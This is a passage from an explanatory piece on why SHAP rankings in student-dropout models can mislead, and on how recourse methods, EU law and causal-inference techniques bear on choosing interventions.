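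Collider bias can come from how the data were collected. Healthcare Economist's *What is collider bias* (2022) describes a survey in which both attendance and good grades affect whether a student responds. Among those who respond, attendance appears to improve grades, although in the example it does not. A retention model trained on questionnaires, as in the Saudi study, could pick up similar misleading associations. The analyst cannot fix this by dropping a column, because the data exclude the students who did not respond.

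### Reverse causation

Leaving college can also affect the feature. The best-known example in retention is Course Signals, a system developed at Purdue University that shows a green, yellow or red light for each student's standing in a course. According to Purdue's figures in EDUCAUSE Review, the share of students retained after four years was 69.4 percent among those who never took a course with the system, 86.5 percent among those who took one, and 93.2 percent among those who took two or more.

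In *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer*, Caulfield (2013) argued that the causation might run the other way. Students who drop out during the year take fewer courses, so they also take fewer that use Signals. The effect can be large. Suppose one student in five leaves after the first term and the rest stay for at least four terms. Each term, a random quarter of enrolled students take a course with a warning system that has no effect.

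1. Of 200 students who leave, 50 have taken such a course and 150 have not.
2. The 800 who stay have four chances. About 547 take at least one such course and 253 take none.
3. Retention is therefore 547/597 = 92 percent among students who took a course with the system, and 253/403 = 63 percent among those who did not.

The useless system appears to raise retention by 29 points. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* describes a fuller simulation by Alfred Essa, an analytics researcher at McGraw-Hill, in which students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. The simulation reproduced a retention gain like Purdue's, even though the chocolates had no causal effect.

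Caulfield also pointed out that in the programme's early years, students who took just one Signals course stayed at a much higher rate than those who took none, but this advantage disappeared as more courses adopted the system. A real benefit should have persisted. The reverse explanation accounts for the disappearance, because once Signals was common, even students who left early had usually taken one course with it. None of this proves that Signals had no effect on retention. Caulfield expected a smaller positive effect, and the critics did not dispute Purdue's separate finding that the system improved grades within a course.

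Any total that grows while a student is enrolled, such as adviser meetings or library visits, can rank high for this reason. Fixing a cutoff date and a risk set, as for leakage in time, removes much of the problem. *Regularity as Structural Amplifier, Not Trap* (2025), a study of dropout in an engineering programme, applies a similar date rule to every feature. Even with such rules, a feature can reflect a decision the student has already made, like the missing work of the student who had planned since October to transfer.

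### Help that went to struggling students

When a college directs help to the students who need it most, the help can look harmful. Suppose half the students are struggling, and tutors see 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. Without tutoring, 60 percent of struggling students and 90 percent of the others would stay. Tutoring raises retention by five percentage points in both groups. The following table shows the results for 2,000 students.

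| | Tutored | Not tutored |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 600 students, 390 stay (65%) | 400 students, 240 stay (60%) |
| Not struggling | 100 students, 95 stay (95%) | 900 students, 810 stay (90%) |
| Everyone | 700 students, 485 stay (69.3%) | 1,300 students, 1,050 stay (80.8%) |

Tutored students do better in each row but worse overall, by 11.5 points, because most of them were already struggling. An administrator who saw only the bottom row might cancel the programme and lose 35 students a year. Offering it to everyone would retain 65 more.

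Tutoring looks more important when the model gets the direction of its effect wrong. Without a column for whether students are struggling, the model gives tutoring a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.052, and the estimated effect has the wrong sign. If the college adds an accurate column for struggling, the sign becomes correct, but tutoring's value falls to 0.023, far below the 0.15 for struggling.

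Discounts are the equivalent in the Microsoft simulation, where sales staff give the largest ones to the customers who seem least interested. In the simulation's formula, a one-standard-deviation increase in a customer's need for the product multiplies the odds of renewing by about 3.5, while the maximum discount of 50 percent multiplies them by only about 1.2. The data don't include need, so the low interest of the customers who received discounts masks the discounts' small benefit.

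*Use of SHAP values for identifying differences in behaviors for subpopulations* (Talamás-Carvajal and Ceballos-Cancino, 2024) gives an example from Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. The university requires some students to join an academic support programme with mentors, regular meetings and courses on study habits. In the test data, 34.9 percent of students in the programme dropped out, compared with 16.5 percent of the rest. A feature recording how students performed in the programme's courses ranked fifth of 39 in an XGBoost model of the whole population, but 29th among programme students alone.

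The researchers suggest that the feature ranked high in the whole population because it captured these students' existing tendency to drop out. Its fall to 29th place among programme students supports this, since within that group it no longer separates them from everyone else. The researchers also take the low rank as a sign that the courses have little or no effect, but the ranking is not evidence of that. Everyone in the group was in the programme, so the rank reflects only how well students' results in the courses predict dropout. The programme may have kept many students enrolled who would otherwise have left, and detecting this would require a comparison with students who received no support.

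### Why the economy was read correctly

The model in the Microsoft simulation learned the effect of the regional economy roughly correctly. Dillon and colleagues drew the economy values at random, independently of everything else about the customer. No confounder could therefore create a false link between the economy and renewal, and no other feature carried the same information, so the model could not split the effect between features.

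An analyst can partly check a feature's independence in real data by testing whether it is related to the other columns. Ruling out relations with unrecorded variables is harder and requires knowledge of how the organisation works. Features this independent are rare unless someone has run an experiment. The economy is also not a useful target for intervention, because the company can't change it.

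If 400 students apply for 200 places on a mentoring scheme and the college draws lots, a column showing who won a place will have no confounders among the applicants. Its SHAP values could still understate the benefit of mentoring if the model also included later grades, since mentoring may work partly by improving them.

Even when features are independent, SHAP can rank features with no effect among the most important for an individual prediction. Cohausz generated an artificial dataset of 26 randomly sampled yes-or-no features, eight of which had no effect on dropout, and trained a neural network that was 99.5 percent accurate. For at least one student predicted to drop out, SHAP listed seven of those eight among the ten most important features. The features it listed most often did have real effects. Cohausz used a version of SHAP that estimates the values by sampling, so exact calculations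 on trees may do better.

### Real causes that rank low

The opposite error is to drop something useful because it ranks low. One common reason, as in the example of teacher training in Brazilian schools, is that the feature hardly varies. If a share $p$ of students receive some kind of help, and the model has correctly learned that it lowers their risk by $d$ regardless of their other features, then its interventional SHAP value is $-d(1-p)$ for students who receive it and $+dp$ for the rest. The mean absolute value is

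$$p \cdot d(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot dp = 2p(1-p)\,d$$

Suppose an emergency grant cuts the risk of leaving by 20 percentage points, but only 1 percent of students get one. Its score is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.004. A study-skills workshop that half the students attend and that cuts the risk by 3 points scores 0.015, nearly four times as much. Yet if the grant would work as well for other students in financial trouble, it may be the best program for the college to expand. A compulsory first-year seminar scores zero no matter how well it works, because every student takes it. A service the college has never offered has no column in the data.

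A cause can also rank low because its effect passes through features recorded later. Grades, failed courses and credits usually rank highest in retention models, as *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) also notes, but they come late in the chain of events that leads a student to leave.

In *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, removing participation features hurt accuracy much more than removing stable background features. Background can still matter, because it can affect participation. For example, a student who shares one computer with three siblings may log in less and submit work late. If a model already includes logins and submissions, adding data on computer access improves its predictions little, even though lending the student a laptop could be the most effective help.

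Finally, the cause may not have been recorded. When the Monterrey researchers asked mentors what was missing from the data, all of them named students' psychological and emotional well-being. The mentors also warned that this information is personal and hard to obtain. *The Facts Behind the Prophecy*, a follow-up study by Talamás-Carvajal, Ceballos and Hilliger (2025), reports the same answer. If depression causes many students to leave a college, its effects will appear in the ranking as poor attendance, low grades and few logins. Staff who choose interventions from that ranking may offer tutoring and reminders without considering counselling.

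## Can a population ranking say what to do for one student?

Even a ranking that identified every cause correctly would describe a college's students as a whole, while an adviser works with one student at a time. A low-ranking feature can matter enormously to a few students, like the emergency grant that only 1 percent received. A feature can also help some students and harm others. Explanations of individual scores don't average across students, but even an accurate explanation of one student's score may be a poor guide to helping that student.

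### What an average hides

Suppose a college's model uses two yes-or-no features. Half the students have a long commute, which adds 12 percentage points to their predicted risk of leaving. Five percent of the students in each half have lost a scholarship, which adds 50 points. A student with neither problem has a predicted risk of 10 percent, and the average is 18.5 percent.

| Student | Predicted risk | SHAP value, commute | SHAP value, scholarship |
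|---|---|---|---|
| Lost scholarship, short commute | 0.60 | −0.060 | +0.475 |
| No lost scholarship, long commute | 0.22 | +0.060 | −0.025 |
| Mean absolute value, all students | | 0.060 | 0.048 |

Commuting ranks first, although a lost scholarship matters about eight times as much to the students who have lost one. The ranking is still correct for the college as a whole. If both effects were causal, solving the commute for 500 of 1,000 students would prevent 60 departures, while restoring 50 scholarships would prevent 25. But an adviser whose student has just lost a scholarship should start with the scholarship. Restoring scholarships would also prevent about four times as many departures per student helped.

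Effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose half the students at another college have a full-time job, and half of each group take evening classes.

| | Risk with day classes | Risk with evening classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| No full-time job | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Evening classes change every student's predicted risk, but whether they raise or lower it depends on whether the student has a job, and the average effect is zero. The mean absolute SHAP value for class time is 0.025, which shows that class time affects the predictions but not that the direction depends on having a job. A summary plot would show evening students on both sides of zero, but not what separates them.

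Ouassil, Jebbeari and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Actionable Explainability for MOOC Dropout Intervention Using Clickstream Learning Analytics*, report both mean absolute and signed mean SHAP values for a boosted model of dropout from open online courses. The model's top feature, average daily activity in the third week, has a mean absolute value of 0.268 and a signed mean of −0.027. SHAP measures each prediction relative to the average prediction, so a signed mean near zero is normal and is not evidence that a feature is unimportant.

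### Explaining one student's score

Local explanations avoid this averaging. The student who lost a scholarship gets a value of +0.475 for that loss, so an adviser can see what drives the score. Ouassil and colleagues turn local SHAP values into suggested messages.

1. The model estimates each learner's probability of dropping out from up to four weeks of clicks.
2. For every learner above 50 percent, the software finds the feature that raises the score most, among those the researchers consider actionable.
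3. A table that the researchers wrote converts this feature into a message. Low activity on exercises, for instance, produces a suggestion to try one or two practice problems.

On the test data, the system generated 13,237 messages, about 12 percent of them for learners who did not drop out. Although the explanations were personal, roughly three quarters of the messages were of one type, which urges the learner to open the next item in the course and finish a small activity.

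Some of this sameness comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They removed a measure of how varied a learner's activity was in week two because it correlated at 0.95 with a shortfall in navigation between pages, so the navigation measure stood in for both. A local explanation reflects this kind of arbitrary credit in the model, just as a global ranking does.

Two learners in the test data had identical features, so the model gave both a 96 percent risk of dropping out and the same SHAP values, but only one dropped out. Ouassil and colleagues suggest that the learners may have differed in motivation, outside commitments or study away from the platform. No explanation of this model could distinguish the two, and an instructor could probably do so only by talking to them. The researchers did not test the messages with learners or instructors.

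A counterfactual explanation takes another approach. It looks for the smallest change to a person's record that would flip the prediction. If $f$ is the predicted risk, $t$ the threshold for flagging a student and $c$ a measure of how hard a change is, it solves

$$x^{\text{CF}} = \arg\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < t$$

A student at the first college who has a long commute and has lost a scholarship has a risk of 0.72. Moving closer to campus lowers the risk to 0.60, which is still above the threshold of 0.50. Restoring the scholarship lowers it to 0.22, so the restored scholarship is the counterfactual explanation.

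Hidayat, Afuan and Jannah (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning Analytics for Student Dropout*, produced such explanations from a CatBoost model for 96 students with predicted risks between 60 and 80 percent. They let the software only increase trends in behaviour, such as late-semester activity relative to early-semester activity. It proposed four scenarios per student. The predicted risk fell in 372 of the 384 scenarios, and the average reduction was 12.7 percentage points.

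This success rate measures only the model's response. In 152 scenarios the student connects to the campus Wi-Fi on more days, which a student could do by carrying a phone through the library. The features the scenarios may change are also the weaker predictors. When Hidayat and colleagues trained a model on behaviour alone, AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.789, and the share of flagged students who dropped out fell from 83 to 39 percent.

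### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to reverse an algorithm's unfavourable decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's prediction changes, from improvement, where the real-world state changes. In their example, a hospital uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough can take cough drops and pass the screening while still infected, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

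Write $L = 1$ if a student stays and $\hat{L} = 1$ if the model predicts that she will. An earlier method, causal recourse, takes account of how one feature affects another and looks for the cheapest action $a$ with

$$P(\hat{L} = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$$

where $t_r$ is the required probability of success. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action with

$$P(L = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r$$

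The two conditions differ only in whether they use the prediction $\hat{L}$ or the actual outcome $L$, but this affects which actions qualify. Changing a symptom can satisfy the condition on $\hat{L}$, but only acting on a cause can raise the probability that $L = 1$.

König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect of every action. In the three settings where people could easily game the model, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse produced almost no improvement. In one of them, a random forest predicted programming skill, and both methods recommended that applicants add activity to their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which took more effort but made people better programmers.

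The distinction matters even more in retention than in lending. A loan applicant who games a credit model still gets a loan, but a student who lowers her risk score without becoming more likely to stay gets nothing and may drop off the list of students an adviser calls.

Gaming can also stop working once the model is retrained. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied what happens when many people follow the advice and the institution retrains its model on the results. If a college persuades students to log in more and they leave at the same rate as before, next year's model will give logins less weight. In an experiment that predicted first-year college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80 percent after retraining. It did not change for those who had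 followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made symptoms easier to change than causes, so a fall this large may not be typical.

Advice based on real causes can also fail after retraining. In another of their examples, a model rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor activity on GitHub, and in this group the lack of activity indicates low self-direction. When these applicants earn degrees and reapply, a degree becomes a weaker sign of skill. If they make up only a fifth of the new training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree but no GitHub activity. Tutoring data could lose its predictive value for retention in the same way if the college tutors only students who were already struggling.

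Readers also have to check how a method defines improvement. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) includes a model in which people take the easiest action that achieves a required improvement in their predicted score, rather than in the outcome itself.

Improvement-focused recourse is designed to advise one person, but colleges will usually only be able to use it to estimate the average effect on similar students. Estimating the effect on one student requires equations for how every variable causally depends on the others, which colleges rarely have. With only a diagram of what influences what, and no unmeasured confounders, the method gives an average for students who share the characteristics that the action can't affect. For tutoring, these might be students on the same programme with the same school results.

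### Can SHAP at least show how the model would respond?

SHAP values do not reliably show how a student's score would change if one input changed, so an adviser cannot rely on these local explanations even for that more modest purpose. For example, two models might predict risk from the number of logins a week, at a college where each number from one to five is equally common.

| Logins a week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | SHAP value at 3 logins |
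|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

A student with three logins has the same risk and the same SHAP value in both models. One more login would lower her risk to 0.3 in model A and raise it to 0.5 in model B. The SHAP value compares her prediction with the average, so it depends as much on predictions for students very unlike her as on predictions for students similar to her.

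Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference record to the person's own. The theorem makes two assumptions:

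- The feature varies continuously around the person's value, and some of the background data lie outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours in question with simple sloped segments elsewhere.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and must judge whether the prediction rises or falls as the feature increases. They have some probability of being correct for the hardest rising model and some probability for the hardest falling model. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, so the attribution can't guarantee better than chance in both cases.

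The theorem doesn't cover boosted trees, because their predictions change in steps and the second assumption requires slopes. But models A and B are step functions that boosted trees could fit exactly, so the problem can affect trees too. The theorem doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in nearly all the tests. On the tabular data, some simpler methods that examine only the model's local behaviour did better. The experiments did not include tree ensembles.

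A proposed remedy is to query the model directly. An analyst can change the number of logins in the student's record from three to four and run the model again to get a new score. With boosted trees, this takes a fraction of a second. Common boosting software also lets analysts constrain the model before training so that the predicted risk never rises as, say, attendance increases.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no explanation method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its explanations point in a direction that would get the student a good enough prediction, whenever one exists within reach. It is robust if students with nearly identical records never get sharply different explanations.

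A tree with just two splits shows why. Suppose a model predicts a high risk for students who work more than 16 but fewer than 24 paid hours a week, and a low risk for everyone else. Suppose also that each student can change her weekly hours by at most five.

1. A student at 17 hours can reach a low score only by working less, so the explanation must point down.
2. A student at 23 hours can reach it only by working more, so the explanation must point up.
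3. If the explanation changes smoothly between them, it must pass through zero somewhere from 19 to 21 hours.
4. Students in that range can reach a low score in either direction, so an explanation of zero gives them no recourse when they have two options.

In their main theorem, Fokkema and colleagues prove only that at least one continuous function has this problem. Some models, such as linear ones, avoid it. Tree ensembles are not continuous, but they also give an exact condition for when the conflict arises if a person can change only one feature. That condition applies to functions of any shape, including step functions, and they expect most non-trivial models, including decision trees, to have the problem.

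Neither result has an exception for a single list of SHAP values, so the practical answers change the task. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a person several options instead of one, so the student at 20 hours would see both. The CatBoost study similarly produces four scenarios per student. König and colleagues (2025) review other researchers' recourse methods, whose advice is more likely to remain valid when an institution retrains its model, but these methods do not make the advice consistent between similar students.

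### What teachers do with explanations

An explanation also has to make sense to the person who acts on it. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 university teachers of science and engineering, five of them in a pilot. Each of the other 21 considered a pair of courses for which a neural network predicted who would pass. The teachers first chose the features they expected to matter, then saw three unlabelled explanations, one from SHAP, one from LIME and one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong by presenting some signs of passing as signs of failing. The table shows how many teachers trusted each explanation most. In a flipped classroom, students watch the lectures before class.

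| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, open online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, open online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, open online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The wrong explanation received 12 of the 42 votes, compared with the roughly 14 expected from random picking. Only three teachers chose the same method for both their courses. Swamy and colleagues think teachers trusted whichever explanation matched their existing beliefs. That is plausible, but prior beliefs can't fully explain the choices, because the features a teacher had picked beforehand agreed with the explanation she later trusted in only about 26 percent of cases.

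Even so, 18 of the 21 teachers could use the results to suggest at least one change to a course, such as spreading exercises more evenly or shortening videos. Swamy and colleagues took this as a sign that explanations are useful. More worryingly, it may mean that experienced teachers can think of a sensible action for almost any list of features, even if the list is wrong. The study did not measure whether the changes would help, and it asked about whole courses rather than individual students. Some teachers also found it hard to accept that an important feature, such as time spent on videos, did not necessarily contribute to success.

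Newer studies focus more on individual students. Swamy's 2025 thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, adds three user studies to these interviews. In one, 56 teachers evaluated explanations that combine text and charts, from models designed to be interpretable. In another, 20 learning scientists discussed how much it matters when explanations contradict one another. In the third, 114 university students judged whether they could act on mid-semester feedback, which a language model had rewritten in plain words from the output of explanation methods. Students' opinions of feedback are useful but weak evidence about whether they will stay enrolled. The 2026 systems that generate messages and scenarios from boosted trees provide less evidence still, because their designers tested them only on stored records.

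### What a student is owed in law

In the United States, the federal law on education records (FERPA) lets students inspect their records and ask for corrections but gives them no general right to an explanation of a risk score. European Union law goes further, although retention scoring doesn't fit neatly into its categories.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on AI uses it classifies as high-risk. In education, these are systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assess the level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Predicting dropout doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A score that only prompts an adviser to phone a student probably isn't covered, but one that moves students into an easier programme probably is. The Act exempts some listed systems that do minor or preparatory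 tasks, but not those that profile people, as a retention model does.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them using the output of a listed high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A student who loses a grant partly because of a score might qualify. The struggling student in Ontario whom the model rated low-risk would have a harder case, even if EU law applied, because nobody made an identifiable decision to leave him without help.

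The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 under a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The postponement concerns the rules for classifying and building high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear when a student can first rely on that article. A college should check the Act's consolidated text before planning around either date.

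Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, restricts decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A college normally falls outside this rule if an adviser reads the score and then uses her own judgement. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A college that hands out scarce support strictly in the order of a vendor's list could come close to that degree of reliance.

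If a decision falls under Article 22, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that disclosing a complex formula does not meet the duty to provide this information. Telling the person how much different data would have changed the result may be enough. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. A college could therefore meet its legal duty with a statement that is true of its model but would mislead a student who took it as advice.

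## Can causal methods turn a ranking into an estimate of what would help?

Causal methods can estimate what an action would do, but only if the analyst supplies assumptions that student records don't contain, such as which variables influence which and whether the records cover every important confounder. A ranking can suggest features to investigate, and estimating the effect of acting on them then takes five steps.

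1. Name an action the college could take.
2. Draw a causal graph of the action, the outcome and whatever influences them.
3. Use the graph to choose what to adjust for and what to leave out.
4. Estimate the effect.
5. Work out how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

### From a feature to an action

A college could respond to the feature "few logins" with reminders, a laptop loan or a simpler course site. These could raise logins by the same amount but have different effects on retention. An estimate should therefore be for one specific action, such as "an hour of tutoring a week from week five, compared with the usual support". The start date matters because anything recorded later may be a consequence of the tutoring.

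A causal graph has one node per variable, including variables that nobody recorded, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the earlier tutoring example, tutors mostly saw students who were already struggling, so arrows run from struggling to both tutoring and retention. These arrows form a second route between tutoring and retention, called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the action. As Martin and Haufe explain, holding a confounder or mediator fixed closes the path it lies on. A collider closes a path by itself, but holding it or one of its consequences fixed can open the path.

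The analyst wants to close every back-door path and leave open the paths that lead forward from the action. For tutoring that starts in week five, the choices might be as follows.

| Variable | Place in the graph | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Grades in week four | Influence who gets a tutor and who stays | Adjust |
| Grades at the end of term | Improve with tutoring and help students stay | Leave out |
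| Answering an end-of-year survey | More likely for tutored students and for those who stay | Leave out, and include students who did not answer |
| Distance from the tutoring room | Influences only who gets a tutor | Leave out, since adjusting makes the estimate less precise |

Adjustment compares tutored and untutored students within each group, then averages over the groups in the same proportions for both:

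$$P(\text{stay} \mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(\text{stay} \mid t, z)\,P(z)$$

In the tutoring example, $z$ is whether a student is struggling, and half the students are. Retention with tutoring is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.80, and without it 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75. The estimated gain of five points equals the true effect, although the raw comparison showed a loss of 11.5 points.

Dillon and colleagues suggest controlling for a variable when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide part of an effect, while omitting a necessary one can produce a spurious effect. This is a sensible default for features recorded before the action began. It is risky for later features, because adjusting for a collider such as the survey can also produce a spurious effect.

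### Double machine learning

Real student records contain too many confounders to adjust for by comparing groups in a table. Double machine learning adjusts for them with prediction models, such as boosted trees. Let $T$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome and $X$ the confounders.

1. Train a model $\hat g$ to predict the action from the confounders, and compute the residual $\tilde T = T - \hat g(X)$.
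2. Train a model $\hat m$ to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and compute $\tilde Y = Y - \hat m(X)$.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the action residuals. The slope is the estimated effect:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i \tilde T_i\, \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde T_i^2}$$

Each student's residuals should come from models trained on other students, a practice called cross-fitting. Otherwise, the models can partly memorise a student's data, which makes her residuals too small.

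The tutoring example shows why the slope recovers the effect. Among struggling students, 60 percent have a tutor and 63 percent stay. Among the others, 10 percent have a tutor and 90.5 percent stay.

| Students | Action residual | Average outcome residual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling, tutored | 1 − 0.60 = +0.40 | 0.65 − 0.63 = +0.020 | 0.05 |
| Struggling, not tutored | 0 − 0.60 = −0.60 | 0.60 − 0.63 = −0.030 | 0.05 |
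| Not struggling, tutored | 1 − 0.10 = +0.90 | 0.95 − 0.905 = +0.045 | 0.05 |
| Not struggling, not tutored | 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 | 0.90 − 0.905 = −0.005 | 0.05 |

All four groups lie on a line with a slope of five percentage points. If the effect differs between students, the slope gives extra weight to groups in which close to half the students receive the intervention. Suppose tutoring raised retention by ten points among struggling students and had no effect on the others. The average effect over all students would still be five points, but the slope would be 7.3, so a college that relied on the slope would overestimate the gain from tutoring everyone.

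Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning on their simulated subscribers to estimate the effect of advertising, which had wrongly appeared to raise renewals in the XGBoost model. Controlling for the other seven recorded features, they correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). But a high p-value doesn't prove that an effect is zero, especially when the action hardly varies after controlling for the confounders. In this simulation, advertising spend is 90 to 99 percent of a customer's product use, plus an amount for recent upgrades, so little variation is left. If a college tutored everyone below a certain grade and nobody above it, tutoring wouldn't vary at all among students with the same grade, and the method couldn't estimate its effect.

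The same procedure failed for discounts. Because the data don't include the customer's need for the product, it estimated a large negative effect when the true effect is small and positive. Nothing in the output shows that this estimate is wrong and the one for advertising is correct.

The estimated effect can also depend on which controls the analyst chooses. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, used sales data from a large retailer to estimate how sellers' slowness to respond affects sales. When they controlled only for negative customer perception, slower sellers appeared to sell more. When they added out-of-stock items and underperforming products, the effect became negative, and they accepted that sign as correct because they had expected it. It may be correct, but they chose the controls from a plot of which features carry overlapping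 information, and such a plot can't separate confounders from mediators. Adding controls until the estimate looks sensible mostly confirms what the analyst already believed.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No calculation on the recorded data can rule out a missing confounder, but an analyst can ask how strong one would need to be. Suppose an unrecorded yes-or-no trait, such as motivation, raises retention by $\gamma$ whether or not a student has a tutor. Suppose also that, among students with the same recorded features, it is more common by $\delta$ among those with a tutor. The adjusted estimate is then too high by

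$$\text{bias} = \gamma \times \delta$$

If motivated students are 20 percentage points more likely to stay and are 25 points more common among tutored students, the bias is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which would account for the entire five-point gain. The college can then consider whether differences that large are plausible, perhaps by checking how much a recorded trait, such as school grades, differs between tutored and untutored students.

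A common summary is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding proposed in 2017. It starts from the risk ratio $RR$, the larger risk divided by the smaller:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

If a hidden confounder is linked equally strongly to the action and the outcome, each link would need a risk ratio of at least $E$ to explain the result away. In the tutoring example, 25 percent of students without tutoring leave, compared with 20 percent of those with it, so the risk ratio is 1.25 and the E-value is 1.8. Motivation could plausibly be linked that strongly to both tutoring and leaving, so this result would be fragile in a real study.

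### Causal versions of SHAP

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the ranking itself. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, change the quantity that the features share. For a set of features $S$, the value becomes the average prediction if someone set those features and let the consequences reach the others:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

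This requires a causal graph of the features. Asymmetric Shapley values, by Frye and colleagues (also 2020), require only an order. They average over sequences in which causes enter before their effects, so an early cause gets credit for what it brings about later. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley ("causal context") was designed to remove collider bias. It sets the other features by intervention but only observes the feature it is ranking:

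$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(S)\right]$$

The two invented colleges with identical data show how these differ. At one, attendance affects retention through the exam result, and at the other, logins only reflect commitment. The table gives mean absolute values, assuming the model predicts the true retention rates and the analyst supplies the correct graph.

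| Method | Attendance | Exam result | Logins | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP, interventional | 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.150 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.045 | 0.123 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

Causal and asymmetric values correctly give attendance some credit and logins none, but only because the analyst has specified which way the arrows point. If she had drawn the arrow from logins to commitment, logins would have received 0.045 or 0.090 too, and she could not have detected the mistake from the data.

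cc-Shapley gives logins and attendance the same value even with the correct graph. Observing that a student logs in often is evidence of commitment, and the method counts that evidence. It does solve the problem it was built for. In the example of the patient who ate before a glucose test, cc-Shapley gives breakfast a value of zero, while causal Shapley values still suggest that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes. Do-Shapley, a variant that uses the actual outcome in place of the model's prediction, gives zero to both breakfast and the glucose reading. Martin and Haufe count this against it because the reading is informative. For someone choosing what to change it is the right answer, since altering a glucose reading does not cure diabetes.

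cc-Shapley is also expensive. It needs up to two models for every set of other features, which for one of 20 features means about a million models, and it assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Its values no longer add up to the distance between a prediction and the average.

These methods only divide credit among the features. Getting an irregular attender to attend regularly raises her chance of staying by 18 percentage points, but the table doesn't include this figure. An analyst who knows the causal graph can calculate it with the adjustment formula, without a causal ranking.

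*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley's rule for a different purpose, to rank confounders for one named action. It divides up the distortion from confounding, which is the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people minus the fully adjusted effect. For tutoring, that is −11.5 − 5 = −16.5 points, and all of it goes to struggling, the only confounder. With more features, the method measures how much distortion remains under different sets of controls and scores each feature by its average contribution to removing it.

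In simulated data with 17 features, the five true confounders took the top five places over ten runs. On data from a randomised trial of HIV drugs, the scores were close to zero, as they should be when treatment is assigned at random. A college could use the method to learn which background data it most needs when evaluating a tutoring scheme. The method assumes that adjusting for all the recorded features is enough, so it can't reveal a missing confounder. Contributions can also cancel, so a feature with a score near zero may still matter in combination with others. A high score shows only how much a feature distorts the comparison, so it doesn't make the feature a good target for intervention.

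### From SHAP to theory

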